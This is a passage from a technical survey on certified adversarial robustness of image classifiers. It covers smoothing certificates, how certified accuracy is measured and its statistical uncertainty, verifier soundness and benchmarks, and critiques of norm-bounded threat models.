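A system that receives only x + δ cannot compute this, because it cannot run the generator on x. UCAN's prediction procedure first generates σ and μ for the input it receives. When that input is attacked, the procedure uses σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ), and the theorem does not cover the result.

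The comparison with standard smoothing also fails, because the label in UCAN's certification-wise variant depends on x. In standard smoothing, an evaluator needs x to measure the radius around it, but the system needs only x + δ to return its label. Calling UCAN's guarantee conceptual does not resolve this, since a user wants to know what happens when the system receives a perturbed picture.

An extreme example shows how much the clean input can contribute. Suppose an ordinary, undefended network tells cats from dogs with 95% accuracy. The generator runs this network on x and picks the offset μ(x) that turns x completely black if the network outputs "cat" and completely white if it outputs "dog". The base classifier f returns "cat" for dark pictures and "dog" for bright ones. Even with noise of level 1 in every value, all 100,000 votes agree, so the certified L2 radius is about 3.8 and the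 calculated certified accuracy at that radius is 95%. But an attacker can change a cat picture imperceptibly so that the undefended network outputs "dog". The generator then turns the picture white, and f returns "dog".

Centring the certificate on the received picture does not fix this defence. With σ and μ fixed at the values computed for the attacked cat picture, the classifier returns "dog" throughout the ball, including at the clean picture. But if the system had received the clean picture, it would have computed a different offset and answered "cat".

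Nothing in the paper suggests that UCAN's generator was built to do this, but the theorem permits it. Hong and colleagues also observe that the trained generator produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise. How much of the reported gain depends on the clean picture is unknown, but an evaluator could find out by attacking the full system and running the generator on each attacked picture.

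A valid certificate would need a bound on how much the generator's output can change. If σ were constant and the offset could move by at most K per unit of change in the input, an attack of size ‖δ‖₂ would shift the centre of the noise by up to (1 + K)‖δ‖₂, and the radius would shrink by a factor of 1 + K. For an unconstrained generator, K may be very large. If the generator picked from a short list of settings, the developer could also smooth its choice, as Sun and colleagues do.

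UCAN's pattern-wise and dataset-wise variants avoid this question because the developer chooses σ and μ before any query arrives, so the system uses the same values for x and x + δ. But their gains are much smaller. Dataset-wise noise modestly improved certified accuracy at a given radius, while pattern-wise noise improved it slightly on MNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10.

Both did better when Hong and colleagues measured the certified region by its volume, which increases when pixels that matter little get extra noise. For example, if an input has two values with noise levels of 0.5 and 2, and R = 1, the volume measure is 1, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2. But an attacker limited only by the L2 norm can still put the whole change into the first value, where the guarantee ends at 0.5.

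### Adaptive defences without certificates

Many uncertified defences also adjust themselves to each query. Some run an optimisation that changes the received image before classifying it, and others change the network's weights or activations. They face the same difficulty, because they adapt to x + δ, and an attacker who knows the procedure can account for it when choosing δ. The optimisation can also hide the gradients that standard attacks follow, which makes a defence look stronger than it is.

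Croce and colleagues tested nine such defences in 2022 and found that none significantly improved on a good classifier that stays fixed. Some weakened the underlying classifier, including the defences by Kang and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues described earlier, which lowered accuracy under attack by one to two percentage points. In these two cases, most of the remaining robustness came from adversarial training of the fixed network before any query arrived.

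## How certified methods are scored and what they reach

Croce and colleagues could judge adaptive defences only by attacking them, so a better attack may still lower any defence's score. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and a certifier certifies at radius ε. Evaluators can measure it without running an attack, so a better attack cannot lower it.

### From clean pictures to accuracy under attack

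The earlier result that accuracy under attack is at least the certified accuracy on clean inputs is Theorem 5.3 of Mangal and colleagues. Let D be the distribution that clean inputs come from, and let F* be the function that returns the true label of any input. Certified accuracy over the whole distribution, which they call verified robust accuracy (VRA), is

VRA(F, D) = P(F(x) = F*(x) and the certifier certifies x at radius ε), with x drawn from D.

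An attacker who stays within the budget ε turns D into a distribution of attacked inputs, D′, and the classifier's accuracy on it is

Acc(F, D′) = P(F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ)).

By the theorem, VRA(F, D) ≤ Acc(F, D′) for every such attacker. The theorem assumes that clean inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of every clean input. The proof uses only the second assumption, which also implies the first. If two clean inputs with different labels were 2ε apart or closer, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

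If the true label can change within the budget, an input can count towards a classifier's score even though an attacker can make the classifier wrong. Suppose the true label of a number is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards, and a useless classifier returns A for every number. At the clean input 0.48, the classifier is correct and certifiably constant, so the input counts towards its score. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move the input to 0.53, where the true label is B but the classifier still returns A. For pictures, assuming that the true label stays the same means assuming that no change within the budget turns a cat into a dog in a person's eyes. Mangal and colleagues add that when a dataset does not meet the 2ε condition, every classifier has to trade some accuracy for robustness.

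The theorem also assumes a sound certifier. A smoothing certifier may wrongly certify a non-robust input with probability α, so the measured score can be too high by α on average. At the usual α of 0.001, this is a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the error from using a finite test set.

### How many pictures stand behind a score

An evaluator can only measure certified accuracy on n test inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence the true value is no lower than the measured one minus

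√(ln 20 / 2n).

| Test pictures | Typical use | Allowance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | small studies with a complete verifier | 12.2 |
| 500 | smoothing on ImageNet | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | the full CIFAR-10 test set | 1.2 |
| 50,000 | the full ImageNet validation set | 0.5 |

Researchers use only 500 pictures because sampling takes a lot of computation. Mangal and colleagues report that smoothing is typically evaluated on 1% of the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative allowance because it holds for any score. For a score near 50% on 500 pictures, the usual normal approximation gives an allowance of about 3.7 points, which is still larger than many published improvements.

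Comparing two methods on the same pictures removes some of this uncertainty, because only the pictures on which their results differ matter. Suppose that, out of 500 pictures, method A certifies 25 that B does not, and B certifies 15 that A does not. A then leads by two percentage points. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. Readers can do this calculation only if the researchers publish the result for each picture.

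### What two scores must have in common

Two scores at different norms or budgets measure different things, and most papers state both. Other choices are easier to miss.

For smoothing, the number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified, even when the vote is unanimous. Lin and colleagues report that smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, followed by a Clopper–Pearson bound. Public leaderboards usually require at least 99.9% confidence in each certificate, according to Mangal and colleagues. A bound computed from an approximation of the noisy votes, as in Lin and colleagues' method, does not belong in the same column as one computed from real votes, even if both are labeled 99.9%.

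The noise level is another such choice. Researchers often test several noise levels and report the best result at each radius, so the curve may not belong to any one classifier. In the ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues, the constant noise level with the higher clean accuracy certifies nothing at an L2 radius of 2, so a user who picks it cannot also get the best score at that radius.

For complete verifiers, the score depends on the time limit and the computer, because an evaluator counts an image as uncertified when time runs out. Timeouts lower the score but don't make it unsound. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, allowed five, because results from a yearly competition suggest that a leading verifier solves few more cases after that.

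Training data can matter as much as the method. Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images to the training set has raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8 percentage points. They cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 where doubling the training set gained about 5%. A new layer design trained with generated images may therefore beat an older one trained without them, even if the design itself contributes nothing.

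Evaluators also need to check whether a reported score is certified accuracy. The share of inputs with a certificate is higher, because it includes inputs that are certified with the wrong label. A certificate may also cover a classifier that nobody can deploy. One version of UCAN, for example, computes its noise from the clean image, so its scores do not count as certified accuracy in the standard threat model.

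### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues' 2025 comparison includes recent smoothing results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The ImageNet rows below show the best result from its four methods at each radius, and the CIFAR-10 rows show results at two constant noise levels.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 57.0% | 86.6% | constant noise, 0.25 | probabilistic |
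| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | 19.3% | 48.0% | constant noise, 1.0 | probabilistic |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 64.4% | 74.4% | constant noise, 0.5 | probabilistic |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 52.4% | 74.4% | constant noise, 0.5 | probabilistic |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.5 | 34.8% | 74.4% | constant noise, 0.5 | probabilistic |
| ImageNet | L2, 2.0 | 25.2% | 75.0% | Multiscale | probabilistic |

All of these are smoothed classifiers, so their scores cannot be used to compare smoothing with Lipschitz networks or with methods built for L∞. The ImageNet scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that the classifiers were tested on 500 images and that each score has a margin of error of several percentage points.

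At an L2 radius of 0.5, the ImageNet score is higher than the CIFAR-10 score, although ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The attacker is allowed the same total L2 change on both datasets, but changing a whole ImageNet picture means spreading it over 49 times as many values. Scores at the same L2 radius on different datasets are therefore little evidence of which task is closer to being solved.

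Progress is easier to see at a fixed noise level. With noise of 0.5, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 57% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier in 2019 to 74.4% for the one in Sun and colleagues' comparison six years later. With noise of 1.0, it rose from 44% to 56.0%. The formula for the radius did not change over that time, so the gain comes from networks that recognise noisy pictures better.

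Lipschitz networks, whose guarantees are deterministic, have also improved. Le and Cao reviewed eleven papers on certified robustness and recorded each paper's largest gain over earlier work in any experiment. The largest gain was 2.7 percentage points for BRONet, the 2025 design with orthogonal layers, and 8 points for LipNeXt, the 2026 design that reaches billions of parameters. A typical gain is smaller, since these figures come from each paper's most favourable comparison.

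For L∞, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 in 2018, and 6.1% of downscaled ImageNet images at 1/255. Le and Cao report that the two 2021 papers on L∞-distance networks gained at most 2.0 and 4.6 points over earlier methods, and that SABR, a 2022 method that trains on small boxes, gained at most 7.3 points. These gains can't be added to the 2018 scores, because the papers started from different baselines and the largest gains may be for different perturbation limits.

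### The gap between certified and empirical scores

Developers report higher robust accuracy when they do not need a proof. Brau and colleagues give the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 74%, from a network trained on adversarially perturbed versions of 300 million generated images. They do not state the norm or budget for this figure, so it cannot be meaningfully compared with a certified score.

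In 2018 results, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks of size 0.031, and the best certified network of that year reached 32.0% certified accuracy at nearly the same size, 8/255 (about 0.0314). These scores come from two networks trained for different purposes, so the 15-point difference is not the share of images whose robustness is unknown.

Part of the gap comes from certifiers that cannot handle networks trained only to resist attacks. Li and colleagues report that most incomplete certifiers prove little about such networks, while complete verifiers can prove high robustness for small ones. Attacks had therefore given fairly accurate estimates of these small networks' robustness. Complete verifiers cannot handle large networks, so nobody knows how much of a figure like 74% would remain under the strongest possible attack. Mangal and colleagues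 noted in 2023 that no certifier applied after training had produced a useful L2 result for adversarially trained networks, even those of the modest size used in verification competitions.

Certified training makes networks easier to certify but somewhat lowers their clean accuracy. Mangal and colleagues still find that, where the two can be compared, the best certified training procedures score well above adversarial training followed by certification.

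They also argue that the gap has no basis in theory. If inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, a perfect classifier exists that is both robust and easy to certify. One such classifier scores each class as minus the distance from the input to the nearest clean input of that class. Moving the input by δ changes each score by at most ‖δ‖, so one class's lead over another changes by at most 2‖δ‖. At a clean input, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at most −2ε, so the correct class leads by at least 2ε and no change smaller than ε can overturn that lead.

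Building this classifier requires having every clean input in advance, including pictures nobody has taken yet. A developer has a finite training set and has to guess the rest, and the argument sets no limit on how many training pictures a good guess would require. Evidence from uncertified training suggests the number may be very large. The 74% network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Its developers fitted a trend to their results and estimated that reaching about 90%, where the trend flattens out, would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

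### The same recipe with a different random seed

A network's initial weights are random, and the order of its training examples usually is too. Running the same training program with a different seed, the number that starts the random generator, therefore gives a different network. Le and Cao measured how much the seed affects the share of inputs a verifier can certify.

One study trained ten small networks on MNIST, differing only in the random seed, and stopped each when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. It then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on the first 100 test images for each network at several L∞ budgets. It repeated the experiment with images of the Martian surface, training networks to detect frost and stopping at 84% accuracy.

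| Dataset | L∞ budget | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points, partly because training stopped at a fixed accuracy. All ten networks were tested on the same 100 pictures, so the choice of pictures does not explain the spread in certified shares.

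The spread looks less alarming next to the means. Between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If each seed only shifts this curve left or right, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.001, or 14% of the budget. Le and Cao chose budgets over which the certified share falls from high to low, and in that range a small difference in radius has the largest effect on the percentage.

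The networks also had ordinary training, with no loss term rewarding robustness, so nothing in the training controlled how robust they became. Certified training might reduce the variation between seeds because it pushes the margins or bounds towards a target at a chosen budget, but the study did not test this.

Le and Cao call published improvements unconvincing because the largest gain they found in the eleven papers was 9.85 points, the standard deviation on MNIST is up to 28.9, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it compares variation among small, ordinarily trained networks with gains from certified training and smoothing on other datasets. On the Mars pictures, the standard deviation was significantly above the second-largest gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly above the largest (p = 0.17).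 Still, readers of those papers can't tell whether a method is better or just had a luckier random seed, which a few repeated runs would help show.

Choosing the best of the ten networks by its test result is a form of tuning on the test set, so its score there will tend to be too high, although each of its certificates still holds. Le and Cao checked whether lucky seeds stay lucky by splitting their 100 pictures into two halves. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on the Mars pictures. With 50 pictures per half, sampling error alone can be around 7 points, as large as most of the differences between Mars seeds, so the weak correlations may partly reflect the small size of the test. A developer can avoid an inflated score by choosing the seed on one set of pictures and reporting the score on another.

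### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

A verifier can also be wrong about a single network, because many proofs assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed program rounds the result of every operation.

Suppose a network computes its margin as (a + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, where a is 0.4. The exact result is 0.4, so a proof in exact arithmetic certifies the input. In single precision, the standard 32-bit format, the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart, so the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the program returns a margin of 0. If the program does the subtraction first, it returns 0.4. Graphics processors often add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines.

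Ordinary networks do not contain such large constants, and their rounding errors are tiny. These errors matter when the margin is also tiny, or when someone designs a network to exploit them. Le and Cao describe a 2021 method by Jia and Rinard that efficiently finds counterexamples to false robustness claims and constructs networks on which incomplete verifiers give wrong results. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues, built to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were incorrect. The benchmark's cases were chosen for their difficulty, so this error rate does not carry over to ordinary test pictures, but it is well above the 0.1% that smoothing explicitly allows.

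### Testing verifiers on known answers

To catch a verifier's mistake, a tester needs to know the right answer from another source. This is hard for an ordinary network because the verifier is the tool people would use to get that answer. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* by building networks whose robustness follows from their design.

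One of their designs uses pairs of units that can't both be zero. For example, with a single input t between −1 and 1, the units could be ReLU(t + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − t). The quantities in brackets add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the correct class's score is the larger of the two units and the rival's score is fixed at 0, the label never changes. But either unit can be zero, so a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both being zero at once, and must then split the problem into cases. The tester can add pairs until the verifier runs out of time.

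Other designs shrink every perturbation layer by layer, or collapse the whole L∞ box to a single point before a large network processes it. Troxell and colleagues made 225 robust cases from nine designs and gave five verifiers ten minutes for each. Adding up the results by design gives these totals:

| Verifier | Cases proved robust, out of 225 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 |
| PyRAT | 160 |
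| Marabou | 122 |
| nnenum | 105 |

The lower totals are partly due to network designs that a verifier cannot process at all, such as those with attention layers. Most of the other failures are timeouts, which are harmless to a user because the verifier returns no result.

Several verifiers classified small robust networks as non-robust when the researchers set ε to 0.999 times the exact radius, which they had computed with an optimisation program. With ε this close to the radius, a verifier's rounding tolerance can exceed the remaining margin. Such errors lower certified accuracy but do not invalidate the guarantee.

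Certifying a network that isn't robust is the dangerous error, and a test made only of robust cases cannot reveal it. Troxell and colleagues therefore also set ε slightly above the exact radius, so that an adversarial example was certain to exist. One popular verifier certified such networks as robust. It mishandled conditions joined by "or", which come up whenever more than one other class could overtake the correct one. Its developers have since fixed the fault, but any certified accuracy that relied on that part of the program before the fix may be too high, and the score alone is not enough to tell.

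Some of the known answers are less certain than others. Of the 225 cases, 22 use polynomials in place of ReLU. For these, the researchers searched from 50 random starts for a point where the label changes, and accepted a case as robust if they found none. Certification was meant to replace this kind of evidence. The remaining designs have proofs, although the exact radii depend on an optimisation program that does its own rounding.

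Troxell and colleagues also looked at why verifiers run out of time, using measures such as how loose the interval bounds are and how many input values affect the margin. In a standard set of 90 MNIST problems, the last 16 had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than the rest. On the polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN averaged under ten seconds on the cases it solved in each setting but left others unsolved after five minutes, so extra time may not help much in hard cases.

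### The verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers provide networks, inputs and properties, and the verifiers try to prove or refute as many properties as they can within a time limit. The sixth edition took place in 2025. Le and Cao report that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025.

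That record depends partly on the hardware. α,β-CROWN runs much of its computation on a graphics processor, which the competition provides. Troxell and colleagues ran all five verifiers on an ordinary 32-core server processor. Their tests included two older problem sets from the competition's field. On one, Marabou solved 20 of 30 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 15. On the other, PyRAT solved 47 of 90 and α,β-CROWN solved 41. A developer without a graphics processor might therefore not follow the competition's ranking when choosing a verifier.

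The competition has no independent source of correct answers. When verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances, the organisers take a majority vote, so a correct verifier is marked wrong if most others share a rounding problem. When no verifier produces a valid adversarial example, the organisers assume the verifiers are sound and treat the network as robust at that input. A false proof of robustness can therefore go unnoticed if an adversarial example is hard to find. The 2025 organisers also found that rounding can make the same check give different results on different hardware.

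VNN-COMP scores programs on how well they verify finished networks, so a training method that makes networks easier to verify gets no credit. Mangal and colleagues also pointed out in 2023 that the competition tested only L∞ changes. It therefore excluded Lipschitz networks built for L2 guarantees and smoothed classifiers with probabilistic guarantees. Developers of those methods rely on scores they measure themselves.

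## Why norm limits are the common test, and the case against them

Like most of the field, the verification competition tests only norm balls. Researchers have good reasons for using them, but most of these are about what is easy to prove and compare. Critics have complained since at least 2018 that real attackers don't limit themselves to such changes.

### What a norm ball offers

A proof about every permitted change needs an exact description of those changes. A norm supplies one, because anyone can compute the distance between two pictures and check it against the budget. A rule such as "any change that leaves the cat recognisable" gives a certifier nothing to compute. Mangal and colleagues call norm distance the cornerstone of formal verification tools, and argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning between arbitrary pictures precisely enough for a proof. This is a good argument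 for exact sets in general but not for norm balls in particular, since "any change inside a 5 by 5 square" is just as exact.

Norm balls are also convenient to compute with. An L∞ ball is a box, so it can be propagated through a network layer by layer using interval bounds, while Lipschitz constants and Gaussian noise both suit L2 distance. Li and colleagues built their survey around the norm-bounded attacker because methods for it are well developed and researchers can extend them to other threats. The first reason is partly circular, since the methods are well developed because so many people have worked on this attacker. But the general approach is older than the study of adversarial examples. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, connect it to robust optimisation, in which engineers and financial analysts plan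 for the worst case within a fixed set of uncertain data.

A small ball also makes labeling easier. An evaluator needs the true label of every attacked picture but cannot ask people to label them all, and inside a small ball each picture keeps the label of the clean input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this advantage in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which is otherwise a long critique of the norm ball. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote the critique, so this account of his intentions is first-hand.

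Shared budgets let researchers compare results across papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks more than 120 models under L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common image corruptions. The corruption ranking is evidence that a shared test does not have to use a norm.

Mangal and colleagues mainly argue that a model must at least tolerate tiny changes to its input if it is to be used where security matters. If a change means nothing to a person but still flips the label, the model must be relying on something unrelated to the object in the picture. They compare such a model to a classifier that recognises dogs by the tennis balls beside them.

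A model that meets a minimum robustness requirement may still be unsafe, and training for robustness often lowers clean accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also points out that features which tiny adversarial changes can overturn may still hold up under blurring, compression or changes of contrast. A hospital that expects no attackers might reasonably want a model that uses such features.

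### Rotation as a ball in one dimension

Methods built for norm balls can also help against changes that no small ball contains. Rotating a picture changes its pixel values greatly, but one number, the angle, describes the change. Mangal and colleagues cite several certifiers that put the norm limit on such a parameter instead of on the pixels. According to Li and colleagues, the usual technique is to split the parameter's range into tiny intervals and bound how much the picture can change within each.

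Suppose that a picture changes by at most 3 in L2 length per degree of rotation, and that the attacker may rotate it by up to 10 degrees either way. The certifier divides this range into 200 intervals of 0.1 degrees and checks the picture at the middle of each. Every other angle in an interval is within 0.05 degrees of the middle, so the picture at that angle differs from the checked one by at most 0.15. If all 200 pictures get the same label with a certified radius of at least 0.15, no permitted rotation changes the label. A 10-degree rotation may change the picture by up to 30, far more than any L2 radius in the results above.

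The number of checks multiplies with each extra parameter. If the attacker can also shift and resize the picture, a proof with 200 intervals for each parameter would require eight million checks. When the defender has only the rotated picture, the proof must also account for pixel differences, because rotating a digital picture back does not restore its exact values.

These certifiers use norm certificates as components, which is a good reason to keep improving them. But certified accuracy at 36/255 does not measure robustness to rotation, because an evaluator still has to run the 200 checks.

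### Attackers who choose their own input

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the attacker need not start from a given picture or hide the change. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Does a norm ball cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | No compelling case found | In part, since some undetectable changes have a large norm |
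| A given input, with its content preserved | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | Only the smallest changes |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards | No |
| Anything with the required content or function | Spam and malware | No |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone | No |

Pirates' viewers do not mind obvious changes, so pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Spammers can draw an image from scratch. In the last three rows, the attacker either has no clean input or picks it freely. A certificate would then prove that a spam image gets the same label as slightly different spam images, which does not help if the filter already labels it harmless. Certified accuracy is also no longer a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because that theorem assumes the attacker does not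 choose x.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes to its input, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock over a stop sign or put a bag on it, instead of fooling a self-driving car with a subtle pattern on the sign, the attack researchers often cite. The simpler methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would also stop a human reviewer from reading it.

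Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes one column of 32 pixels from one extreme to the other. Few people would notice, but the change has an L2 length of √96, or about 9.8, which is 69 times the usual budget of 36/255. Its L∞ size is 1, the largest possible.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which Madry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer's attack changed only background pixels at least three steps from the digit's strokes, which left the digit legible, and it succeeded on every picture. Drawing a line across the picture in a random direction also worked, after a median of six tries. A norm ball large enough to include the background changes would also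 contain other digits, so a better norm-ball defence is unlikely to stop this attack.

In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier.

Goodfellow suggests weighing errors on clean inputs against errors under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one example, a defence was better than no defence only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. For the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers of Sun and colleagues, raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy from 86.6% to 48.0% but raises certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 from zero to 19.3%. By the same calculation, if a developer counts answers under attack as correct only when they are guaranteed, the noisier classifier is better only when attacks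 of that size make up more than two thirds of inputs.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits constrain the attacker artificially, and defend them as a minimum requirement. This is a fair reply to the claim that norm robustness is worthless, but it also means high certified accuracy is not enough to call a system secure.

Vision-language models, newer systems that answer questions about pictures, may provide the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed that small L∞ changes can mislead commercial models of this kind. An attacker who wants people to believe a model's false account of a picture has a reason to keep the picture looking untouched. But even this attacker can choose the picture, and can use changes that are hard to see but large in norm.

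### Switching norms, reading a radius and choosing a method

Cullen and colleagues raise more practical objections. They warn that an attacker can use a different norm from the certificate's. Their theorem gives the size, in the attacker's norm, above which a change can fall outside the certificate's guarantee.

The usual conversion between norms gives this same limit, so a defender who converts the radius before relying on it loses no protection because of the switch. Every change has both an L2 and an L∞ size, and the guarantee holds for any change in the certified set. A defender who expects both kinds of attack can certify both balls, but both certificates must cover the same classifier. An L2 certificate for a smoothed classifier and an L∞ certificate for a separate network protect neither model against both attacks. Cullen and colleagues suggest judging methods by their coverage across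 several threat models, which would reward a classifier that has both certificates.

Critics also object that a radius means little by itself. A ball of radius 2 around an input might contain every other sample in one dataset and none in another. Researchers can supply some of this context by measuring how far apart the classes are.

On MNIST, Li and colleagues note that an L∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can be robust at that radius, which makes the 93% certified accuracy that researchers had reached at 0.3 by 2022 impressive. For CIFAR-10, Súkeník and colleagues estimate the largest L2 radius at which balls around all the test pictures would not overlap. The usual budget of 36/255 is only about 3% of that radius. These comparisons are rough, because a person might see a different object well before a picture reaches its nearest neighbour.

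A third complaint is that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing a certification method. Cullen and colleagues say that papers rarely compare memory use, running time and how well the work can be split between processors. Smoothing requires many runs, but they can be done in parallel, and each needs only enough memory for the model. Interval bounds use more memory. Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may also be a poor guide to how a method will perform on a user's own data.

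Li and colleagues partly answer this complaint with a decision guide. They recommend linear relaxations or networks with specially built Lipschitz layers for L∞ attacks on small and medium datasets, and smoothing for most other cases. They found that the more precise verifiers could not finish within a day per input on large existing networks. But the guide draws on results up to August 2022, before Lipschitz networks could certify ImageNet images, and it does not include estimates of the memory or time a developer would need, so the complaint largely stands.

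### Why perceptual similarity is hard to certify

If norms match human perception badly, one remedy is to limit the attacker with a measure that matches it better. The most widely used candidate is LPIPS, which passes two pictures through a trained network and measures the distance between the features computed for each. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm limit with an LPIPS limit in 2020, and their defence generalised well to attacks it had not been designed for.

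But LPIPS is itself a neural network, so attackers can fool it too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that small L∞ changes to a picture can produce a large LPIPS distance between the original and the altered copy. In *LipSim* (2023), Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues successfully attacked newer measures that combine several vision transformers.

A learned similarity measure can fail in two ways. If it assigns a large distance to two nearly identical pictures, an attacker can make an imperceptible change that falls outside the certified set. It can also assign a small distance to a cat and a dog, in which case the certified set contains pictures with different true labels, and a classifier that gives them all the same label must be wrong on some. Mangal and colleagues conclude that an attacker could fool the classifier and the similarity model at once, so any certificate that depends on such a model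 is unsound.

A proof that covers every picture within a given LPIPS distance would be valid for that set, even if the set did not match what people see. Norm balls do not match it well either. The more immediate obstacle is computational, because a certifier would have to bound the classifier's scores over a set whose shape depends on another neural network, the one that computes LPIPS. Such a set has no simple form to propagate through the classifier's layers.

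Ghazanfari and colleagues build a similarity measure with provable guarantees by limiting its Lipschitz constant. Suppose a measure compares pictures by the distance between their features g(x) and g(x′), and g has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Adding δ to one picture then changes the measured distance by at most ‖δ‖₂, so a tiny L2 change cannot make two similar pictures seem far apart. This guarantee is another norm certificate. It does not prevent the measure from rating different pictures as similar, since a function g that gives every picture the same features also satisfies the limit.

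### What norm robustness does for other changes

A norm-ball score would be more useful if it also predicted robustness to changes outside the ball. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) checked this on ImageNet with attacks that had not been used to train the defences, including four new ones. Existing defences had little robustness to these attacks.

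Training against norm-bounded changes has mixed effects on accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, especially with fog or altered contrast, and also lowers accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits. It cites two earlier studies that found improvements, one on CIFAR-10 and one on a smaller version of ImageNet. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that both adversarial and certified training help on corrupted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

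The kind of corruption explains part of the disagreement. CTBENCH suggests that these training methods mainly protect inputs very close to each picture, and that changes to the whole picture fall outside that range. For example, adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture makes a change with an L2 length of 5.5 and an L∞ size of 25.5/255, well beyond the usual budgets. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that smoothed classifiers did drastically worse under low-frequency corruptions, which vary slowly across the picture.

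*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports the accuracy of smoothed classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The accuracy below is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at some radius above zero.

| Training method | Average certified L2 radius, all severities | Accuracy, mildest corruption | Accuracy, most severe corruption |
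|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise only | 0.343 | 68.6% | 59.6% |
| Stability | 0.302 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.447 | 68.1% | 58.6% |
| MACER | 0.409 | 73.5% | 63.5% |
| Consistency | 0.444 | 69.5% | 62.0% |

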